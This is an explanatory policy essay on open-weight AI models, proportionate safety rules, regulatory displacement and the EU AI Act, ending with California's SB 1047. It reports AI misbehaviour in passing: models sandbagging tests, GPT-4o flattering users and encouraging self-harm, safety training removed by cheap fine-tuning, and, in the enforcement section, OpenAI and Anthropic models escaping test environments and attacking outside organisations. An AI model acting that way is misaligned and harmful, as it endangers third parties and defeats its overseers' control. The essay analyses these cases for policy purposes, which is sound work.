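# Proportionate AI safety rules, competitiveness and open-weight models

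## Open-weight models, safety rules and the test of proportionality

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps control of it, and others use it through an app or another online service. Llama, from the American company Meta, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are open-weight models, while Claude, from the American company Anthropic, is closed. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months.

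Governments have begun to write safety rules for the most capable models, both open-weight and closed. They fear misuse, meaning deliberate harmful use by a person or group, and loss of control, meaning a model acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct or stop. Complying with safety rules costs developers money and takes time, and the rules bind only developers within the law's jurisdiction. A country with strict rules may therefore lose development or customers to developers who take fewer precautions, and end up no safer. Open weights make this problem worse because a model published in one country is available in every other, and nobody can recall it.

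### What publishing the weights changes

A model's weights are the numbers in the long series of calculations that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training adjusts them over a vast number of examples. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

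Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many releases advertised as open leave out the training data or part of the code, so an outsider can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it. Developers often attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but these licences can be hard to enforce. Meta's licence barred military use, yet Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

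*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traced the benefits and risks of publishing a model's weights to the same few properties. More people get access to the model, and they can customise it far more deeply, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data). They can also run it on their own machines, so a hospital can process patient records without sending them to anyone. The developer can neither withdraw the model nor see what people do with it. Criminals therefore get the same privacy as hospitals, and no release policy can give it only to hospitals.

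Most of the safeguards around a closed model depend on the developer running it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens to these safeguards when a model's weights are released. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can switch off the filters that screen requests and answers, because they are separate pieces of software. The developer can no longer monitor use centrally, and without user accounts it cannot check identities or ban anyone. It also cannot recall the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, which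 deters casual users, but existing copies keep circulating.

Some safeguards are part of a model's weights, so they remain in downloaded copies. Trained refusals are one example, but users can remove them. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data lasts longer, because the model then has less dangerous knowledge to draw on. According to Bengio and colleagues, this filtering can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues report mixed results. Filtering out a whole scientific field, such as the biology relevant to weapons, has worked in several experiments and failed in at least one. Filtering does little to reduce general tendencies such as toxicity, and nobody yet knows how well it can work for hacking, where attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. They also expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data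 will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make tampering harder.

Safeguards on closed models also fail. Users trick the models into giving forbidden answers, and some developers sell fine-tuning access that customers can use to weaken the safeguards. Open and closed models differ in degree on these points, but only the developer of a closed model can fix a mistake for everyone at once.

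### Kinds of rule, and how to judge them

Safety rules for AI developers fall into a few families, and most actual laws mix them:

- Disclosure rules oblige a developer to publish or report how it assesses risk, what its tests found and what has gone wrong.
- Pre-release testing rules oblige it to look for dangerous capabilities before outsiders can use the model.
- Licensing rules require an authority's permission before a developer trains or releases a model.
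- Access restrictions limit who may obtain a model. They range from staged release, in which the circle of users widens step by step, to a ban on publishing weights.
- Chip controls limit exports of the processors that training requires, and so act on the ability to build a model at all.

Several laws cover models based on their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. Training compute is a rough stand-in for capability.

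In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) describe the three-part test that European Union law uses to decide whether a measure is proportionate. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim consistently and reaches some minimum of effectiveness. It must be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work equally well. It must also be balanced, meaning that its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. Courts leave regulators some discretion where the assessment is technically complex. The principle binds the Union's own institutions, but anyone can apply the same test to an American or a Chinese rule.

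A hypothetical ban on publishing the weights of any large model, meant to keep expert help from would-be makers of biological weapons, shows how the test works. The ban is suitable if it makes such help noticeably harder to get. It fails on necessity if compulsory testing, with a ban only for models that fail, would protect people just as well. If it passes both steps, the lives it protects must still be weighed against the research, products and privacy lost. A testing requirement that is a minor burden for a large company can put a small one out of business, and Mougan and colleagues include the provider's size among the factors to weigh.

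Displacement occurs when a rule causes development, use or risk to move to less regulated places. It matters to both suitability and balance. If people can download equally dangerous help from a foreign site, the hypothetical ban may not meet the minimum level of effectiveness. If the foreign substitute is worse or harder to find, the ban does some good, but less than intended.

### The argument from displacement

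The argument has four premises, and it needs all of them:

1. The rule is costly enough to change what developers or customers do.
2. They respond by moving their activity, rather than by complying or giving it up.
3. The place or provider they move to takes less care.
4. The resulting risk comes back across the border.

For open-weight models, the last premise is the easiest to accept, since a model published in one country can do harm in any other. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, made the argument in its July 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which examined whether the US government should restrict the publication of weights. NTIA listed as one drawback of restrictions that investment and talent might move to more permissive jurisdictions. It added that if other capable countries did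 not restrict publication, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. Industry makes a similar argument. According to PPC Land, 77 firms signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the government to avoid premature restrictions on open models that could push innovation overseas.

A stronger version of the argument holds that restriction makes matters worse by moving people into channels that nobody can inspect. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, expects restriction without a supervised alternative to lead to informal use, deeper dependence on foreign cloud companies and a shift in demand towards providers outside Western rules. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whose organisations suspected or knew that employees were using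 prohibited AI tools. Both facts support the premise that people move to other channels, but neither shows how large the effect is. The smuggling figure would need to be compared with the value of the chips that the controls did stop, and some prohibited use, such as editing a memo with a chatbot, poses little danger.

OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will move AI development to places with minimal oversight. The best reply disputes both how much regulation slows development and how little oversight exists elsewhere. Abiri (2025) answers the warning in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, arguing that the slowing effect of regulation is mostly assumed. He cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's technological lag far more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration and rigid labour markets than to its digital regulation. China,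 the supposed destination, has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for roughly six months while regulators assessed it.

That reply is a good answer to the blanket claim that regulation drives AI abroad, but a weaker one to objections to particular rules. Some of Abiri's evidence comes from a British scheme in which financial firms test products under a regulator's supervision and then reach the market faster. Firms apply to join the scheme, so it provides little evidence about the effects of mandatory rules. A country can also regulate AI strictly without addressing the same dangers. Özcan and colleagues say China's 2023 measures focus mainly on content control, intellectual property and user rights, and less on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

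### Four ways of moving

People who invoke displacement often have different events in mind, and the evidence for one is no evidence for another.

Developers may relocate. Abiri cites a survey, from the submissions of the British industry group Tech Nation, in which 43% of UK founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. But founders who consider moving may not do so, and these founders had several reasons, including access to capital. If a law applies to companies that sell in a market, wherever they are based, a company that moves must also still comply to keep its customers there.

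Customers may switch to foreign models even if domestic developers do not relocate. This is the quickest form of displacement, since a business can replace a restricted domestic model with a foreign open-weight one in the time it takes to download and test it. It is also the form most likely to remove safeguards, because the customer moves from a monitored service to an unmonitored copy.

If safety rules slow domestic developers down, foreign ones may overtake them. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that such a short-lived lead is not worth lasting damage to safety. The other side uses the same fact to argue that when leads are short, even a brief delay can lose them. They disagree about how much a few months' lead is worth, which benchmark scores cannot settle.

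Finally, developers may withhold products from a country with strict rules. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, warns that overly strict and broad rules in the UK could deny its citizens the benefits of AI without significantly reducing global risk. Withholding a product does not in itself create new danger elsewhere, but the lost benefits count as a burden when judging whether the rules are proportionate. A threat to withhold products is also more credible against a small market than a large one.

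### The displacement rate

Climate economists have long faced the same problem. A carbon price in one region can push steelmaking into another, where the mills emit as much or more. IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations body that reviews climate research, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. A displacement rate for AI rules can follow the same pattern:

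$$\text{displacement rate} = \frac{\text{risk added elsewhere because of the rule}}{\text{risk removed at home by the rule}}$$

Suppose a rule removes 100 units of risk at home and 40 units reappear abroad. The displacement rate is 40%, and the net reduction is 60 units. These numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Displacement reduces a rule's benefit, but it defeats the case for the rule only when the rate nears 100%. Above 100%, the rule increases total risk. For example, if 120 units reappeared after 100 were removed, total risk would rise by 20 units.

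The climate estimates vary too widely to support confident guesses in either direction. Two of the modelling studies that the IPCC reviewed estimated leakage from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, at about 11%, with ranges of 5–15% and 6–17%. Another estimated 25% to 130%, largely because it assumed that producers in different countries make interchangeable goods and that large producers gain from growing larger. Reviewers of the evidence thought the high figures unlikely in practice, since transport costs, local market conditions and differences between products favour producing at home. Governments had also tended to exempt the industries most able to leave.

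Model weights have no transport costs, which suggests more displacement than in steel or cement. But a customer who needs the very best model, or one from a supplier it trusts, has fewer alternatives than a customer who needs an adequate and cheap one. The analogy with carbon emissions fails on measurement, because emissions are measured in tonnes and there is no unit for the risk of a cyberattack or an epidemic. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that harm shifts from regulated to unregulated domains and from visible to opaque actors, where conventional monitoring misses it. A regulator may therefore notice that it has reduced a risk but miss any that has moved elsewhere. This is a reason to look for displacement, but it isn't evidence that displacement is large.

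### The argument from irreversible release

The case against open release of dangerous models is that errors are hard to correct afterwards. Tests can miss a capability that users discover months later. A developer can respond if the model is closed but not if it is open, so one company's misjudgement becomes permanent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made this argument in July 2026. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* reported that he wrote that open weights potentially carry a higher risk wherever they come from, because guarding and monitoring them is very difficult and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". Anthropic sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in the matter, but its statement says it does not want a ban, and the company calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

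The argument has a moral part too. The developer and its users share the gains from a release, while harm from misuse falls on people who had no say in it. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. None of the victims agreed to the release. (A rule aimed at the most capable models would not have helped them, since image models of this sort are small.)

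Defenders of openness can answer that restriction also harms people who had no say, including anyone injured by a security flaw or a faulty medical system because outside researchers could not examine the model. They have a long precedent in software. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the text of the July letter, notes that open-source code now supports most of the internet, as well as US military systems. Even so, a restriction is easier to correct than a release. A government can lift an excessive restriction next year, though a year's benefits will have been lost and perhaps some customers will not come back, but it cannot undo a release. Irreversibility makes a dangerous release worse, but a permanent release of something harmless does no harm, and neither, on the face of it, does the release of something that everybody already has.

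### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor and colleagues set out the standard version of this idea in February 2024. They asked how far open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that in most cases past studies had not clearly made this comparison. For instance, a study showing that a model gives dangerous advice proves little about marginal risk until someone checks whether a search engine gives the same advice. Their definition covers only misuse, not loss of control.

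NTIA adopted the idea five months later and made it stricter. In its *Background* chapter, NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with published weights than without them, greater than the risk from other technologies and lesser AI models, and additional to the risk from weights already in circulation. The agency found the 2024 evidence insufficient to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor developments and stay ready to act.

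The condition about weights already in circulation is the contentious one, because the baseline rises with every release. To use invented numbers again, if ten successive models each add five units of risk, no single release looks alarming, but together they add 50 units. Bengio and colleagues warn of this accumulation. NTIA had foreseen part of this problem and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

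Marginal risk and displacement can also describe the same fact. If a foreign open-weight model already provides 90 of the 100 units of danger that a new domestic release would bring, blocking the release removes only 10 units. An analyst can reach that figure by counting only the marginal danger, or by counting all 100 units and subtracting the 90 that users can still get from abroad. An analyst who starts with the 10 marginal units and then takes off nine-tenths for displacement to the same foreign model has counted that model twice, and will put the rule's benefit at 1 unit, a tenth of the correct figure.

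All of this is hard to measure in advance. Most research, as NTIA observed, examines models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release.

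## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Most of the Act covers AI systems in particular uses, such as hiring or medical devices, but one part covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks. Since 2 August 2025, that part has applied to developers who offer such a model in the EU, even as a free download, wherever they are based. The duties increase with a model's training compute and are lighter for some open-source models, so the Act is an early large-scale attempt to make AI safety rules proportionate.

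### Two compute thresholds

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, the lower threshold, and can generate language, images or video. The threshold is only indicative, so a model above it may be too specialised to qualify, and one below it may still count. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

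The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from such models. The developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models, but it has to find the model and make the case itself.

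Developers of models with systemic risk have four further duties. They must evaluate the models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware against theft and misuse.

### What open-source developers are spared

Developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold do not have to write the two sets of documentation or appoint a European representative. They still need the copyright policy and the summary of training content. The exemption requires published weights, a published description of the architecture and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. Developers lose the exemption if they charge for commercial use. PPC Land reports that they also lose it if they collect users' personal data in exchange for access, unless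 they do so strictly for security. Many open-weight models therefore do not qualify. Meta's Llama licence, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so open-source developers of these models have the same duties as other developers. The Commission says it exempts open models because they support research and already provide transparency. Since outsiders can examine an open model directly, this justifies sparing its developer some paperwork, but not the safety tests that the Act requires for models with systemic risk.

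Companies that modify someone else's model count as providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, they only have to document their changes. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses adapt existing models and should not bear all the Act's obligations for a small modification.

Gomes objects that the most dangerous modifications are among the cheapest. He cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, and to Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Any plausible compute threshold that covered such a change would also cover nearly every harmless one. The people most likely to make such a change are also unlikely to file documentation. A better target for the rules is the original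 developer, who can test before release how easily others could remove the safeguards.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states developers' duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns them into specific measures. Developers can sign the Code to demonstrate compliance, and those who don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

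Under this chapter, a developer writes a framework describing how it will handle four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, tests the model, applies safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It then sends the Commission a report on the model, and the Commission checks the developer's reasoning. After a serious incident, the developer must file a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

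The chapter waives its security measures for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This reasoning is based on marginal risk, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developers. Developers that don't sign still have the same legal duties, but the Commission has to check more itself, often at companies that are harder to question.

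### Two open-weight models on either side of the line

The usual estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in training. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The model needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to process a token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

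Meta reported that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model uses all 405 billion of its parameters to process each token. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, released that December. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, about 37 billion in this case. The formula uses the number of active parameters because FLOP measure the arithmetic the computers do.

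| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Compared with 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 times the line |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | one-third of the line |

Meta's figure for Llama is also 3.8 × 10^25. Using V3's total parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place it above the 10^25 threshold.

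According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 roughly matched Llama on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (88.5% against 88.6%), and beat it on a set of mathematics problems (90.2% against 73.8%). DeepSeek ran these tests itself, but Llama used more than eleven times as much compute, and the scores show no comparable advantage. R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, is V3 with extra training. DeepSeek put the cost of that training at about $300,000, so R1 is also well below the compute threshold.

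Developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^24 in a little over two years. A fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of capable models and also catches large models whose capabilities are no longer exceptional. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes it necessary, but lowering it would also bring in developers of harmless models.

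Compute also doesn't indicate how people will get access to a model. A closed model and an open-weight model with the same training have the same FLOP count, but nobody can withdraw the open-weight model once it is released. Below the compute threshold, the Act's only adjustment for openness is to reduce the developer's duties.

Still, compute has practical advantages as a first filter. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when the model can't yet be tested. The threshold also spares most small companies. Meta reported about 31 million processor-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. At $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its own training, that would cost $62 million, and reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost around $16 million. A business adapting a model for its customers will not cross the threshold by accident. But a model below it may still be dangerous, so the Commission's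 power to designate such models is very important, and the Commission will need capability tests to use that power well.

### How much testing is proportionate?

Mougan and colleagues took up this question in the journal *Science* in February 2026. Several of them work at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, though they write in a personal capacity. They apply the legal test of suitability, necessity and balance to a single evaluation that a regulator might require of a developer, rather than to a whole measure, as is usual.

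An evaluation is suitable if it yields enough information about a particular risk, and the paper proposes four criteria for judging this. The evaluation should be realistic, so a hacking test should include incomplete information and messy systems. It should be sensitive enough to detect changes in ability, which it cannot do if every model passes or every model fails. It should be specific to the harm in question, and it should meet the standards of measurement science. An evaluation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, so someone must still decide what degree is sufficient.

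The regulator shouldn't require an evaluation if another gives at least as much information with less burden, because the more burdensome one is unnecessary. Burden includes the cost of developing and running the evaluation and its intrusion on the developer's business, for example by requiring access to sensitive parts of the model. On a graph of burden against effectiveness, the remaining evaluations form a curve that economists call a Pareto frontier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that test A gives 40 points of information for €20,000, test B gives 40 points for €50,000 and test C gives 80 points for €200,000. Test B is unnecessary because A gives the same amount of information for less money, while A and C both lie on the frontier.

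Balancing means choosing a point on that frontier. Test C gives the regulator more information than test A but costs ten times as much. Whether the extra information is worth the cost depends on how dangerous the model seems and how certain that judgment is. Mougan and colleagues mention open-source availability as one early sign that could guide the choice. An open release can justify more testing because the developer will have no chance to correct what it missed.

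Their worked example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing evaluations:

- HonestCyberEval shows the model specific pieces of code that contain deliberately planted flaws. It is cheap and simple to run. Failure is informative, because a model that can't exploit a flaw it has been shown is unlikely to find one unaided. Success is only a weak sign of danger.
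- BountyBench comes closer to the way security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, so it can show where a model gets stuck. It requires testers to set up several systems and costs more to run.
- CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws from discovery through to exploitation. It gives the most reliable results and appears to be the most expensive.

None of the three is redundant, because each includes the least burdensome tests for some level of effectiveness. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if the model does well. The same stepwise approach would improve on the compute threshold, because a low-burden screening test could show whether a model below the threshold, such as DeepSeek V3, deserves closer examination.

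Stepwise testing is reliable only if a model that fails a test lacks the capability being tested. A model may instead fail because the tester prompted it badly, or because it underperformed after detecting that it was being tested, and testing would then stop too early. The cheap first step may also save little for developers of the leading models, because if those models all pass it, the developers will have to run the expensive tests anyway.

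Mougan and colleagues leave three problems open. Nobody has established how much information an evaluation must provide to be suitable. Researchers have no agreed way to decide when two evaluations are equally effective, since one may be more realistic and the other more sensitive, and no single score measures both. They also need to make evaluations cheaper and less intrusive without losing information. Until they solve these problems, the regulator must rely partly on judgement, and developers can't predict exactly what it will ask of them. The paper also leaves aside the possibility that customers will move to a model nobody has evaluated, in which case an evaluation could pass all three steps and still do little good.

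### Do the rules make Europe less competitive?

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, made the best-known case that EU rules hold back European technology companies. His report *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), written at the Commission's request, counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. It found that 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 had reached a value of a billion dollars, and that 40 of them had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. It gave the AI Act's compute threshold as an example of excessive precaution, noting that some leading models already exceeded it.

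That last complaint is weak, because the threshold is meant to catch leading models. The relocations did happen, but before the AI Act existed. Draghi also blamed the EU's fragmented market and a shortage of growth capital. His diagnosis therefore overlaps with that of the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who denies that regulation is the main cause of Europe's technological lag. They disagree mostly about how much regulation contributes to it.

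According to Abiri, Bradford accepts in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that digital regulation imposes real costs, especially on smaller firms. But she argues that some rules also help innovation, such as the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits what the largest platforms can do and so makes it easier for new firms to challenge them. The order of events supports her on the origins of the gap. Google dates from 1998 and Facebook from 2004, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's strict privacy law, applied only from 2018. Such rules may have widened the gap, but they came too late to have caused it.

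Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation. He relies heavily on environmental law, and his main example is California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles, which he credits with helping to create Tesla. His argument builds on the Porter hypothesis, named after the economist Michael Porter, who argued with Claas van der Linde in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovations that partly or more than fully repay the cost of complying.

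The studies Abiri cites support a milder conclusion. They contradict the claim that regulation ruins industries, but they don't show that it pays for itself. He describes a meta-analysis by Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb as confirming that environmental rules consistently drive innovation. Cohen and Tubb found that the effect on productivity and competitiveness varied, and that a clear gain was more likely for a country or region than for an individual firm. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, whose 2017 review he also cites, found that the harm to competitiveness was generally small and that environmental rules encouraged cleaner technology, but that the gains did not appear large enough to cover the regulated companies' costs.

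California's rule is also not a close analogy for AI rules. It created demand for a new product, the electric car, whereas a duty to test models creates demand for testing, which may be valuable but doesn't obviously help anyone build a better model. Some of Abiri's evidence is even less related to AI. To show that investors want clear AI rules, he cites a survey about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth.

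His most useful comparison is with medicines. After a 1992 law let the US drug regulator charge companies fees and set deadlines for its reviews, the median review time for new drugs eventually fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9, though the regulator still had to approve each drug. How much a safety rule delays a developer may depend less on the rule's text than on whether the regulator has enough qualified people to answer quickly.

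Abiri concedes that badly designed rules do damage. He cites estimates that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, with small banks bearing a disproportionate share. Studies of Europe suggest similar harm. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the EU's privacy law drove out about a third of the available apps and that launches of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been intrusive or little used, but the fall in launches is hard to dismiss.

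*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, is especially relevant because it studies a regulatory threshold. In France, many labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Firms just below that size were noticeably less likely to innovate, apparently because growth would have brought them under the rules. The paper estimates that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.4%, with the loss in small improvements rather than major breakthroughs.

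The AI Act's threshold could have a similar effect. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with the systemic-risk duties takes twenty specialists at €200,000 a year each and €1 million of computing, or €5 million in total. A company spending €500 million on a model would pay an extra 1%. A company just over the threshold, with a computing bill of around €16 million, would pay nearly a third more, and might well train a slightly smaller model instead. The threshold could therefore discourage a mid-sized European developer while making little difference to the American companies it is meant to cover.

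Published estimates don't establish what the EU's rules for general-purpose models cost. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, predicted in 2021 that the AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost a fifth. It based this on a study for the European Commission. The researchers who did that study replied that the heaviest costs applied only to companies with high-risk systems and no existing quality controls. The 2021 draft of the Act also contained no rules for general-purpose models, so the estimate doesn't include their cost.

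Withheld products are more direct evidence of harm, but the best-known cases involve laws other than the AI Act. In 2024 Meta excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence for its Llama models that process images, after a dispute under EU privacy law over training on Europeans' data. Apple delayed its AI features for iPhones in the EU until 2025, citing the Digital Markets Act. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in May 2023 that the company might leave Europe because of the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days, and OpenAI later signed the Code.

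Meta's exclusion of European companies from its licence shows that withholding an open-weight model provides little protection. Companies that obeyed the licence could not use the models, but anyone willing to ignore it could still download them.

There is therefore less evidence against the model rules than against European technology regulation as a whole. A company that moves abroad must still follow them if it sells in Europe, as its American rivals must. European start-ups do have one disadvantage, because they must comply from their first release, while American ones can grow in their home market first. For the largest developers, the cost of complying looks too small to explain a decision to leave. The risk to competitiveness is greater for companies near the threshold, and for everyone if the regulator is slow or unpredictable.

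### Enforcement so far

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone major parts of the Act for two years. The EU partly agreed. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also extended the simplified requirements for small companies to firms with up to 749 employees, subject to financial limits. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amendments, lists eight changes for companies to prioritise, none of which alters the compute thresholds or the open-source exemption.

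One of the changes is relevant to open-weight models. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material because their makers did not take reasonable precautions. Because the ban is defined by the harm, it may cover small image models that fall below the compute thresholds.

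The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes as extensive, began on schedule on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3, have until August 2027 to comply.

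The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The office has few people for this work. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that its new enforcement team had 38 members. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the think tank Pour Demain had recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise these models. The amended Act requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, subject to the usual budget procedure.

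The first major test of the rules concerns two developers of closed models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies questions in October and more in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

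The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents. The Commission could answer that companies must also assess systemic risks arising from a model's development, and that these companies may have failed to do so. If the exemption protects them, the Act will have a serious gap, because a model that escapes during testing can do harm before anyone places it on the market.

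The case also shows how much the regulator depends on developers' disclosures. Both companies made their incidents public. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including the compute figures. A developer that understated its compute could avoid the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission noticed what its model could do.

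Open-weight developers outside Europe will be even harder to supervise. If their models qualify for the exemption, they do not have to appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission can designate a capable model, fine its developer and order the model off the European market, but Europeans who have already downloaded it will keep their copies.

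## California's vetoed safety bill and the law that followed

Many of the companies that the EU supervises are based in California, whose legislature has twice passed its own rules for the largest models. In August 2024 it passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have made developers responsible for catastrophic harm from their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder law that mostly requires disclosure. Opponents of SB 1047 had predicted that developers would leave the state or stop publishing weights. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so there is now some evidence about those predictions, though it is limited.

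### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. The compute threshold was ten times the EU's. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model of the time by training compute, was well below that threshold, so the dispute over open weights concerned future models. A state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year from 2027, but the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation. As computing became cheaper, the bill could therefore have failed to cover some very capable models.

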